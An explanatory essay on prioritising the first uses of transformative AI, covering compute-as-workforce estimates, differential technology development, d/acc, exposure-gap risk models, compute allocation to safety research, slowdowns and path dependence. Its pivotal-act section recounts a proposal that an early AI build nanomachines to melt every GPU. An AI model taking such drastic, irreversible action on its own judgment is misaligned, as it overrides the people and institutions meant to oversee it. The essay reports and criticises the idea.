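# Which uses of transformative AI should come first

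## What does it mean to choose the first uses of a transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that can do enough skilled work to change the economy, science or the balance of power on the scale of an industrial revolution. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky made this comparison in 2016. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) examines his definition and three others, and finds all four somewhat ambiguous. Because the term defines AI by its effects, a system can qualify without resembling a human mind or being able to do everything that people do.

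Choosing the first uses of a transformative AI means deciding which tasks will receive the largest share of its work in the weeks or months after it becomes available. These uses can begin with internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without releasing it. This applies especially to frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time. Most writers on the subject worry about the choice between capability research, which aims to make future models more capable, and safety research, which aims to make models behave as intended, to measure their risks or to limit the harm they can do. The system could also look for security flaws in hospital software, design vaccines or answer paying customers' questions.

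### A stock of labour

A trained model is a large file of numbers, and its owner can run as many copies at once as the available chips will carry. Forecasters therefore treat it as a workforce. *Counting AGIs* puts the arithmetic in one line (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work):

*number of AI workers = computing power available ÷ computing power needed to run one worker*

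Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, estimates one company's capacity to run AI models. The research group estimates that OpenAI then had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for around 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations for each token, a word fragment that the model reads or writes. That gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. After checking this range against message counts, Epoch arrived at a median estimate of about 19 trillion.

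Converting tokens into an equivalent number of workers is the uncertain step. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's output equivalent to 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch combines the two methods to estimate 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An interval that wide supports little beyond the claim that one company's chips were already equivalent to a very large workforce on the tasks its model could do.

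*GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, separates the number of digital workers from the share of tasks they can perform. Running more copies raises the number of workers but not the share of tasks, and AI still can't perform every task. In November 2026, none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real tasks from Epoch's own work, according to Epoch's *Our latest work*. Meanwhile, the potential number of digital workers keeps growing. Epoch's *Economic impact of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once.

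The stock of computing power is large but finite, so an hour of chip time spent on one task is unavailable for any other. Owners have to split computing power between developing new models and running finished ones, and then divide the running time among tasks. Published figures mostly cover the first split. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025 for research and training and half for serving users, whereas research had taken the larger share in 2024. Anthropic leaned more heavily towards development. Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Neither figure shows how much of the research the models did themselves,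 or what they researched.

These decisions cause fights. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer in 2024, then less than two years later cut the computing power of one of his teams in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards. Chips are not always scarce, though. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in November 2026. Cheaper chips increase the supply of AI labour, but someone must still decide how to allocate it.

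AI labour can change jobs much faster than human labour. Within the limits of its abilities, a general model can switch from virology to cryptography over a weekend, which a human virologist cannot do. Its owner therefore has far more room to choose what it works on than an employer who hires specialists.

### Three meanings of "first"

"What comes first" can mean the order in which AI acquires abilities, the order in which those abilities change society, or the order in which an owner chooses to put a system to different uses. People mix up these meanings, which weakens their arguments.

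Nobody fully controls the order in which AI gains abilities. In his 2025 essay on "AI for AI safety", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the possibility that AI needs less capability to help parties coordinate than to do research on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the aims their makers intend.

Social change can lag behind invention, because an invention also needs money, demand and people willing to use it. Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* that Charles Babbage designed a programmable calculator in the 1820s but engineers did not complete most of it until 1991, even though workshops in Babbage's day could probably have achieved the necessary precision.

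The owner's order is narrower, and it is the one that somebody decides outright. Suppose a developer has a model that is equally good at finding software flaws, designing vaccines and speeding up the training of its successor. The model's abilities don't determine which of these jobs gets the chips in its first month. A forecast that AI will transform programming before medicine doesn't determine it either, because a prediction of what will happen by default is not a reason to want it. The order in which abilities arrive and the order in which the owner uses them still affect each other. An owner cannot use an ability that does not exist yet, and spending the first month on capability research may change which abilities arrive next.

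### Forethought's three paths

In *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sketched three ways AI might first become a big deal. The paper is mainly about the order of social change, but each path would give an AI's owner different reasons for choosing one use over another.

In a *silent intelligence explosion*, AI has only modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off very rapid improvement. Institutions much like today's then have to deal with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), which may not be under anyone's control. Preparing to automate safety research is especially important in this scenario. It may also be worth trying to prepare for a coordinated slowdown that would lengthen the critical period. Most other problems can wait until superintelligence can help solve them.

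In a *turbocharged economy*, by contrast, AI systems take on larger and larger tasks and drive growth in many sectors. Research speeds up everywhere but still needs humans, and the intelligence explosion comes later. Society learns by trial and error to live with AI agents of roughly human ability. There are more billionaires, many workers become redundant, and different groups may hold power by the time AGI arrives. Forethought's priorities for this scenario include technical and legal frameworks for AI agents, and work to keep power balanced and liberal governments legitimate.

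On the path that Forethought calls *epistemics first*, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, more as background infrastructure than as a tool they pick up for a specific task. People who use the right systems understand their situation better than anyone can today, and large-scale deliberation may become feasible. It would then make sense to prepare for ambitious coordination over more advanced AI, and to rely less on plans that depend on today's ways of making collective decisions. The same infrastructure could mislead people on a large scale, so Forethought also wants ways to measure which tools deserve trust.

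Forethought attaches no probabilities to the paths, but it argues that the silent path gets more attention than it deserves, because technology rarely advances in large jumps and existing systems already seem close to ones that could change a great deal before AGI. It concedes that if the explosion is silent, early safety work will matter more because few other people will be working on the problem. The paths can also overlap. OpenAI serves around a billion users, and in 2025 it used about as much computing power to develop new models as to serve users, a pattern that would fit the early stages of either a boom or an explosion.

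### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea "differential technological development" in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He defined it as trying to slow the implementation of dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He proposed it because bans can be broken. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals can tolerate some cheating, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines could be fatal. Governments and funders can still influence the order in which technologies are developed. Bostrom wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many states had offensive versions, and he wanted research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective gear to stay ahead of biological weapons.

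He also wanted superintelligence early. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that a superintelligence could shorten the dangerous gap between nanotechnological weapons and the defences against them, whereas having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. This argument holds only if waiting would not make superintelligence much safer. People who now want safety research to come first generally believe that preparing during the wait would make it much safer.

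Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set a far higher bar for an early system. He asked what "pivotal act" it could perform, meaning an action that overturns the current situation and still makes a large positive difference a billion years later. On this view, AI research will keep producing more powerful systems for as long as it continues, so a merely helpful use leaves the world in the same danger. The first job should therefore be one decisive task, ideally a limited one, because an AI that does little else might be much safer to build. *Pivotal act* gives an example from a discussion between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo, which is to build self-replicating nanomachines and use them only to melt every GPU, the type of chip on which AI runs. Copying fifty human researchers into computers and running them ten thousand times faster would also qualify,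 because they could do decades or centuries of unhurried work on alignment. Proving mathematical theorems would not, since nobody has explained how theorems alone would end the danger.

The term "pivotal act" caught on in 2020 and 2021, and *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* suggests that most people picked it up from context without reading the definition. One commenter on the post objected that the definition nudges people towards heroic actions, which are mostly not how people make complex systems safer. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch proposed reaching the same result through many acts by many people and institutions, which would take more coordination but less extreme risk-taking. Much depends on how close the race between developers is. Gradual improvements come too late if a second developer could cause a catastrophe weeks after the first succeeds.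 But if companies and governments can slow down together, modest uses have time to add up, and nobody needs the power to destroy everyone else's chips.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) brought Bostrom's idea to a policy audience, using climate policy as its model. Governments brought low-emission technologies forward without waiting for a ban on fossil fuels. The paper proposes doing the same for safety technologies, which modify a risky technology (carbon capture at a power station, for instance), for defensive technologies, and for substitutes that do the same job with less risk. Sandberg, a co-author, sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and says the opposite order would have spared the New World massive epidemics. Changing the order requires someone to foresee a technology's effects and be able to shift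 its timing, and the paper finds that both are only sometimes possible. The original version proposed a "principle", while the later abstract more modestly offers one lens among others.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the idea a political purpose in *My techno-optimism* (2023). His name for it, d/acc, joins "acceleration" to a *d* that can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He would put these technologies first:

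- protection against disease, such as vaccines, air filtering and early detection of outbreaks
- cyber defence
- "info-defence", for disputes in which reasonable people disagree about who the attacker is
- physical infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail

His reasons go beyond safety. He argues that free and decentralised societies can survive without a strong protector where defence is easy, as the Swiss did behind their mountains. He also distrusts plans to save the world that give a small group extreme and opaque power, as many pivotal acts would.

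The objection Buterin found most compelling was that if AGI is three years away, building good things is not enough, and someone must also slow the dangerous ones. He largely accepted this in *d/acc* (2025), a big concession from someone who had said that arguments for slowing technology made him uneasy. He favoured legal liability, above all for users. As a stronger fallback, he favoured the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. For example, industrial AI chips might stop working unless three international bodies signed a permission every week.

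In 2025 the discussion moved from technologies in general to particular jobs for AI. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) calls this "differential application development" and concentrates on speeding up helpful applications, which needs less consensus than slowing harmful ones. Automated negotiation is a good example, because it is far enough from core AI research that building it should barely speed up the development of more powerful models. By December Forethought had identified changes in how people reason and coordinate as the early changes most worth shaping. Carlsmith focused on AI labour itself. He wants frontier AI to work on safety so that progress there keeps up with, or restrains, progress in capabilities, and he considers alignment research the most important of these jobs. The other jobs he lists include cybersecurity, vaccine pipelines, forecasting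 and negotiation.

### Four candidates

Most of the proposals for what an early system should do fall under four headings.

- **Safety research** would come first in order to make each generation of models safe enough to rely on before the next one arrives, chiefly through automated alignment research, in which AI systems propose, run and interpret experiments on models' aims and behaviour.
- **Cyber defence** would use the new system to find and repair software flaws before attackers have a model that can exploit them.
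- **Protection against pandemics** would speed up detection, vaccines and cleaner indoor air before AI makes it easier to create dangerous pathogens.
- **Tools for forecasting, reasoning and negotiation** would help people judge claims and strike agreements they can verify, on the theory that they would then handle every later problem better.

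## Why would the order of uses matter, and can anyone change it?

People would probably use AI for all four of these jobs eventually, so putting one first is worthwhile only if doing it some months sooner changes the outcome and somebody can bring it forward. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue for both points in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025).

### The exposure gap

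A dangerous capability can arrive before its countermeasure. AI might help a small group design a pathogen a year before anyone has a monitoring system that would catch the outbreak early, leaving people without that protection for a year. If the monitoring system came first, the same design ability would do less harm. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, makes a similar point in *Preparing for Launch*, the foreword to a 2025 collection of project proposals. It sees no law of computer science or economics that makes defence keep pace with offence.

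When AI improves quickly, models only a few months apart can differ greatly in ability, so speeding up one application slightly could make a countermeasure available before the threat it addresses. Forethought doubts that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades, because companies will build the valuable ones fairly soon after they become possible. It claims only that months can matter. They can matter even if the boost later fades, so the argument does not require early choices to have lasting effects.

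A made-up example gives a sense of scale. Suppose a threat arrives 12 months before its countermeasure, and that during the gap disaster strikes at a rate of 2% a month. The chance of at least one disaster is then:

*risk = 1 − exp(−0.02 × months of exposure)*

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same kind of formula for the risk that people lose control of AI. Twelve months of exposure give a risk of about 21%. Bringing the countermeasure forward by six months cuts the risk to about 11%. Bringing it forward by more than 12 months would give defenders some time to install it before the threat arrived.

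The same work may also bring the threat forward. This is an example of spillover, where work on one use also advances another. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives the example of AI that finds software vulnerabilities, which is useful for both repairing and attacking systems. Suppose the work that brings the countermeasure forward six months also brings the threat forward two. The gap is then 12 − 6 + 2 = 8 months, and the risk is about 15%. The gap still shrinks if the threat moves forward less than the countermeasure does. If both move forward six months, the gap is still 12 months but starts earlier.

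### What a constant risk leaves out

A real threat is unlikely to stay at 2% a month, because the technology improves and more people gain access to it. Gan's scenario covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly all mental work. It rests on judgements by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting nonprofit. The risk of catastrophe starts at about 0.5% a month and ends at a rate that would mean a 70% chance within a month. Three quarters of the total risk falls in the last three months.

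An earlier countermeasure shortens the gap at its end, which is the worst part if the danger is growing. If the monthly rate in the example rose steadily from zero when the threat arrives to 4% twelve months later, twelve months of exposure would still carry a 21% risk. Six months would carry only 6%, and the eight-month gap with spillover would carry 10%. A growing danger makes the speed-up more valuable and the spillover more harmful.

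Gan separates the risk of having a powerful model in use, which grows every month, from the risk of training a stronger one, which depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Shortening the period of exposure reduces only the first risk, but better safety methods would reduce both.

The simple gap can also exaggerate the danger. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, people may be protected even when the response is slow. Existing restrictions may already cover what the new system can do, or its developer may hold it back until further controls are ready.

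Attackers may also react to whether attack or defence is ahead. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a contest between technologies for hiding a state's nuclear weapons programme and technologies for detecting it. In one scenario, detection starts well ahead and improves in two modest steps over ten years. If the tools for hiding double in power about every three years, they overtake detection after a little more than six years, and the chance of at least one undetected attempt to build a bomb within the decade is 16%. With three larger and earlier improvements instead, detection stays ahead throughout and the chance falls to 0.3%. When the threat is growing steeply, making an improvement two years earlier reduces risk more than making it twice as large.

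If the tools for hiding double every seven months, the same programme reduces the expected number of undetected attempts per decade only from 0.40 to 0.39. If states also try more often once they expect to get away with it, the number is 1.44 without the programme and 0.90 with it. This complicates Forethought's argument, because very fast progress can outweigh a modest improvement in defence instead of making it decisive. But much of the result comes from Allison and Herzog's assumptions. They let the power to hide rise to 120 on their scale, while even the improved detection stops at 82, and detection gets no faster as AI improves. Forethought proposes using AI to speed up the defence too, so the bleak case is most relevant to defences that depend on slow institutions or new hardware.

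### Ways to bring a use forward

Forethought identifies four ways to change the order. One is to supply data and tests for the task. A model learns a job faster when it has good examples and a reliable way to score its attempts. Someone who wants AI to prevent bad decisions could collect records of past mistakes, and someone who wants it to automate a field of research could save working notes and conversations as well as finished papers. A good test also lets a system practise without human help, as the program AlphaGo did by playing Go against itself. IFP adds that many useful scientific datasets already exist on the hard drives of government agencies and universities, but outdated rules or a lack of profit keep them inaccessible.

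Another way to bring a use forward is to build scaffolding, software around a model that helps it do a particular job, for example by giving it tools or breaking the work into steps. Scaffolding can make a use practical before models can manage it unaided. The next model may make the scaffolding obsolete, but Forethought thinks the effort can still be worthwhile if it helps during a critical period, or if the improved system produces data that later systems can learn from.

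The owner of a transformative AI can influence the order of its uses most by allocating computing power, because once AI does most of the research, the chip time given to each field will largely determine how quickly it advances. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gives an example of how reallocation might reduce the risk of catastrophe. A developer that uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers faces a 75% chance of catastrophe. Raising the safety share to about 15% by reducing the customers' share lowers the chance to 58%. Giving safety more than a third at first and tapering off later lowers it to 51%, with the same total loss to customers and no delay to any capability. Early safety research helps more because the knowledge gained provides protection from then on.

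These figures describe a scenario, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. They support spending early more strongly than they support any particular level of risk. Returns also diminish quickly in Gan's models. Moving all of a developer's computing power into safety research would give that research 20 times its usual share but increase the rate of learning only 2.7 times.

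The remaining way to change the order is to make useful tools easier to adopt, which has little to do with AI itself. A tool may work well and go unused because it is awkward, because nobody trusts it with private data, or because the institutions that need it cannot buy it. IFP expects AI to become able to rewrite the ageing code behind critical infrastructure, but it also expects slow government procurement to delay the new software, so it wants officials to fix procurement now. In a step towards faster adoption, the US Technology Modernization Fund (TMF) invited federal agencies in 2026 to propose AI projects, citing an executive order that told them to deploy AI-enabled defensive tools more rapidly. Changes like these bring working defences to hospitals and other institutions sooner, while doing little to help anyone train a stronger model.

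### Would it happen anyway?

Forethought also gives reasons why such efforts might achieve nothing. A company may already be about to build the same tool, so a donor's money would only replace private investment. Cheaper AI may later let anyone quickly reproduce what an early team did slowly. Or a new kind of model may make the work irrelevant, as happened to earlier translation software when deep learning arrived.

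The market objection is strong for profitable uses. Forethought concedes that a push may speed up the most obviously lucrative or fashionable applications by only weeks or a few months. Businesses already have reasons to pay for better forecasts and for software that helps negotiate a merger, so some tools for reasoning and coordination will find buyers anyway. Even then, the market might take a year or two to adjust, and a threat could arrive in that time. A push could bring applications with weaker commercial appeal forward by many months or even years.

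In IFP's examples of these weaker markets, companies have little reason to build AI that checks whether published studies replicate, to test treatments that nobody can patent, or to do basic neuroscience with no product in view. IFP also cites global health grantmaker Jacob Trefethen's list of achievable medical technologies, such as malaria vaccines and tuberculosis vaccines for adults. Together they would save about 3.6 million lives a year, but they probably won't be available within five years. Companies also have weak incentives to work on defence, because a developer whose model helps someone cause a pandemic would bear only a small part of the harm. Governments can sometimes fill the gap. IFP's main example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped produce a COVID vaccine in nine months, more than ten times faster than normal.

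IFP (2026) estimates that more than $25 billion is now flowing into AI for science and into protecting society from AI risks, from funders including the OpenAI Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. An extra dollar probably changes less in these fields than it did in early 2025. But a charity cannot simply buy time on a model that its developer keeps for internal use, so the developer's choice of first uses still matters.

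Forethought answers the other two objections by recommending that the work be chosen carefully. Experiments that run at the speed of living cells and projects that need human participants will be harder to automate later. A well-made dataset is likely to outlast scaffolding written for one model. Sometimes it is better to wait. IFP gives the example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software does what it should. When IFP wrote, doing this for all critical infrastructure would have been prohibitively expensive, but better models could suddenly make it affordable. IFP therefore recommended tracking the models' progress and preparing to deploy quickly rather than starting the work by hand.

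The owner of a new system faces the same choice, on a shorter timescale, between running a task now and waiting for a better model. If a model due in three months will do in a day what the present one does in a month, it is worth using the present one only if someone needs the result before then. Repairing a flaw before attackers can find it is that urgent, but a broad study of social resilience might not be.

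### Speeding up good uses or slowing down bad ones

In the example, delaying the threat by six months would shorten the gap as much as bringing the countermeasure forward by six. Forethought still puts most of its effort into speeding things up, partly because this is more cooperative. Almost everyone can support a better tool for detecting outbreaks, but slowing a technology means working against people trying to build it, often for good reasons. Speeding up also needs less consensus, since a delay can fail if one capable developer carries on.

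Recent experience gives this some support. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the company's other research continues, and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Waiting periods, during which a developer may not use a new model for capability research, would do more if developers kept to them for their full length.

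Building a forecasting tool requires very little international cooperation, but those who want a long delay generally accept that it needs an agreement between governments. The AI Futures Project has called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and Lifland thinks the required years of slowdown would probably need China's cooperation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China, centred on verification because the parties do not trust each other.

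Slowing down looks less adversarial than it did in March 2025, though. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing data on how well the company's models predict text after pretraining and offering to work on shared measures (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). These are still proposals, but they come from the two companies that would have to slow down.

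A general slowdown also differs from delaying one threat, because if the threat and its countermeasure both depend on the same progress in AI, slowing everything lengthens the time between them. Halving the pace in the example would turn 12 months of exposure into 24 and raise the risk from 21% to 38%. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) makes a broader version of this argument about technology as a whole. Once any risky technology exists, halting progress is dangerous too, because progress can bring solutions sooner and make societies rich enough to spend more on safety. The rate of progress that minimises total risk is therefore typically above zero, and may be high. An earlier version of the paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes an exception for sufficiently extreme policy failures, which are roughly what advocates of a slowdown fear.

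A pause before the dangerous capability arrives looks better than one during the gap. In Gan's scenario, pausing capability research for the first 12 months while safety research continues lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Waiting adds little danger because the models at that stage are still fairly weak. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to reproduce the AI Futures Project's own figure of 40%, so the result isn't independent evidence that a pause works. It does show what the disagreement depends on. Delay helps to the extent that people use the time to produce protection, but it hurts to the extent that the protection has to wait for better AI.

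### When good uses hasten everything else

Speeding up a good use might also bring more powerful AI sooner, which worries people who think the world needs more time to prepare. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the risk of losing control of AI rises when development is very fast and less cautious. On that view, the two months of spillover in the example do more harm than two extra months of exposure, because everyone else preparing for the threat also loses two months.

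Forethought expects little of this from negotiation tools. Their success might attract investment to AI, but developing them would also draw talented people away from other AI work. Automating research is harder to judge, since methods that work in one field may help automate another. Forethought would weigh the benefit of having a research tool earlier against how much better prepared the world would have been with more time. It expects the case for building such tools to get stronger as AI does more of the world's important work, because the world will then lose more by going without them.

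There is little direct evidence on how much safety research speeds up capability research. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks, found that within individual companies the correlation between a model's capability and its safety scores varies in sign and averages near zero. This counts against the idea that safety and capability are the same thing. But the audit compares finished models, and a safety technique could still save time for the team training the next one.

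Gan's work on computing power suggests that it would be worth finding out whether safety research also advances capability. In it, a regulator must fix a developer's split of computing power in advance, without knowing which of 13 assumptions about safety research is true. In the ten cases where safety research does not also advance capability, the regulator does almost as well as someone who knows the truth, with a chance of catastrophe at most 0.15 percentage points higher at the main budget. Where it does advance capability, the gap can reach 5.9 points. Such research causes less delay and less loss to customers, so a regulator who knew about this effect could have set aside much more computing power for it. Within this exercise, finding out whether the effect exists is worth more than finding out whether safety research is weak.

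## Do the first uses shape what comes later?

A countermeasure that arrives a few months early can prevent a disaster even if everyone else catches up within the year. The choice of first uses would matter much more if its effects lasted. Economists call it path dependence when a long-run outcome depends on early events, even small ones. The extreme case is lock-in, a state that has become very hard or impossible to leave.

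### How a small lead can last

The simplest model is the Pólya urn. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The chance of drawing red always equals red's current share, so red's expected long-run share also equals its current share. If the first ball drawn is red, the urn then holds two red and one blue, and red's expected long-run share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If someone draws red from an urn that already holds 50 balls of each colour, the expected share rises only to 51/101, or about 50.5%.

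Early draws therefore have far more influence than later ones, although the rule never changes. Red's share eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle near 10%, 50% or 90%, so one color does not usually take over.

If the advantage of being ahead grows without limit, one option's share approaches 100%, and nobody can say beforehand which option it will be. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) cites a theorem that shows this for an urn to which coloured balls are added one at a time, where a colour with a larger share is more likely to be added next.

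In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how this could happen in a market. Buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B, each of which improves as more people adopt it. In a numerical version from Puffert's survey *Path Dependence*, half the buyers would get a benefit of 10 from A and 8 from B when neither has any users, and the other half would get the reverse. Every ten adoptions of a technology raise its benefit by 1 for everybody.

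At first all buyers take their favourite, so A's lead goes up and down like a tally of coin tosses. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everyone buys A and its lead keeps growing. In this example, a lead of one adoption raises A's chance of winning from 50% to about 52%, and a lead of ten raises it to 74%.

The cost of changing the result rises quickly after the market tips. A subsidy of just over 0.1 would lead the next buyer who prefers B to choose it. A hundred buyers later, the subsidy would have to exceed 10, more than either technology was worth to anyone at the start. An outsider who wants to influence the result should therefore act before the market tips.

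Some markets never settle on a single technology. An earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), also analyses diminishing returns, where a technology becomes less attractive as more people use it. Hydroelectric power is an example, because the best dam sites are used first. In such cases, buyers turn back to whichever technology is behind, and the two share the market.

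AI research looks more like the dams, at least in Gan's models, where safety research gains less and less from extra computing power. Diminishing returns like these give a developer good reason to spread its AI labour over several fields. If the first uses of AI do lock anything in, it is probably because of what people build around them.

### Keyboards and reactors

David's example was the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the letters on his typewriter by trial and error to stop its metal type bars from jamming, and the arms maker Remington took over production in 1873. QWERTY's early lead was tiny, with only about 5,000 such machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Some rival machines had no type bars to jam, and the home row of their keyboards held ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words.

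Then touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers used Remington's layout. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and learners chose the layout they would find in offices. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without type bars began offering QWERTY as well. David points out that manufacturers adapted to typists because switching keyboards was cheap for a manufacturer but not for a typist.

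He also believed that the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. His evidence included wartime US Navy experiments, which reported that retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout paid for itself within ten days. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found the Navy's report and criticized its methods in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). The 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout became 75% faster, compared with 28% for the 18 who took further training on QWERTY. But the Navy measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his layout, had run the Navy experiment himself, according to Earle Strong, a professor who later tested the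 keyboards for the government.

In Strong's study, ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new layout. They then improved more slowly than matched typists who practised on QWERTY.

This seriously weakens the claim that the world chose a much worse keyboard, but it does less to weaken David's account of how QWERTY won. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis suggested rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that manufacturers did so in the years that mattered. The keyboard is reasonable evidence that an early lead can outlast its original cause, but poor evidence that the result is harmful. Anyone who wants to put a particular use of AI first for its lasting effects has to show both that an early lead would last and that a lead for the wrong use would do harm.

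Nuclear power is a closer parallel, because a government's first use of the technology influenced later uses. The US Navy chose light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, to power its submarines, and developed them heavily. When a market for civilian power emerged, light water had a long head start and came to dominate, even though many people considered other designs better. Robin Cowan made this case in a 1990 study, *Nuclear Power Reactors*. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* endorses his account and notes that gas-cooled reactors had seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power.

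In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis describe Cowan's later model of how such a lead builds up. Each trial of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about how good it is, so people may stop testing an alternative that would have turned out better. The same could happen if a developer spent its first months on one use of AI and learned little about the others.

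### Could someone see the mistake coming?

Arthur gives a second example, in which lock-in eventually lowers the buyers' total benefit. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and B only 4, but B improves three times as fast and would overtake A after 30 adoptions. Each buyer considers only today's benefits, so everybody buys A, and B never improves.

Liebowitz and Margolis reply that somebody could make money by preventing this. If a company owned B and foresaw its improvement, it could sell B below cost to the first buyers and raise the price later. They therefore count path dependence as a market failure only where people could have known of a better option and had a feasible way to reach it. David's *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997) rejects their classification as misleading for policy. Puffert answers that in most of the well-known cases, nobody knew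 early enough which option would be better.

An AI developer is less likely than Arthur's buyers to end up with a bad order through a series of small choices, because it directs all the copies of its model at once and can accept a poor first month in exchange for a better year. But it can still misjudge which use will be most valuable, and it will care less about benefits that go to other people. Several developers racing each other are more like Arthur's buyers, since none of them can determine the outcome alone.

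### What would make an early use of AI last?

Money is the most obvious way for early uses to shape later ones. The owner of a profitable use can spend the earnings on more chips for the same use. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* gives Facebook and Myspace as an example of how a company that gets ahead, by luck or strategy, can gain further advantages and go on to dominate. This favours uses with paying customers. Programming tools can finance their own growth, but research on model behaviour and repairs to a poor hospital's software mostly cannot. Giving safety work priority for three months would not make it self-financing afterwards. Investors can support a use before it earns anything, but their expectations can also cause lock-in, since, as David observed, a system may win simply because buyers expect it to.

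Working on a task also produces data and skills. Arthur describes how supersonic aircraft improved rapidly once designers had experience with them in flight. If a model spent its first months repairing software, that work would likewise produce records of which repairs worked, and engineers would learn how to check them. The engineers' skills may last longer than the model's. A new model can learn from the old one's records, or may not need them, but people take time to retrain, as the typists did.

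Institutions are harder still to change. Suppose a ministry builds its planning around an AI forecasting system, hiring staff to run it, signing contracts and writing procedures that refer to the forecasts. The ministry might be able to replace the model in an afternoon, but changing everything around it could take years. *Which questions can’t we punt?*, an essay on priorities for AI strategy research, suggests that coalitions and agreement on important ideas may also persist well into the period of advanced AI, because people won't all start deferring to AI advice at once.

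Early work can also influence the design of later models. Forethought uses the term "differential paradigm development" for deliberately helping safer approaches to building AI succeed. For example, developers can build an agent from a language model and scaffolding, which keeps the steps of its work visible, or train the whole system on its final results, which makes its reasoning harder to follow. If they build useful products with the more transparent approach, others have more reason to build on it, and it may gain momentum. Good tests of honesty could also help by giving developers a target.

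Forethought has doubts about this too. Some approaches may win whatever anyone does, and competing with the approach that the richest companies prefer would be very expensive. Pushing a new approach might also speed up AI as a whole more than building a particular application would. Forethought thinks it is more realistic to fund promising early approaches well enough for a serious trial. That fits Arthur's model, in which support has the most effect before one option pulls ahead.

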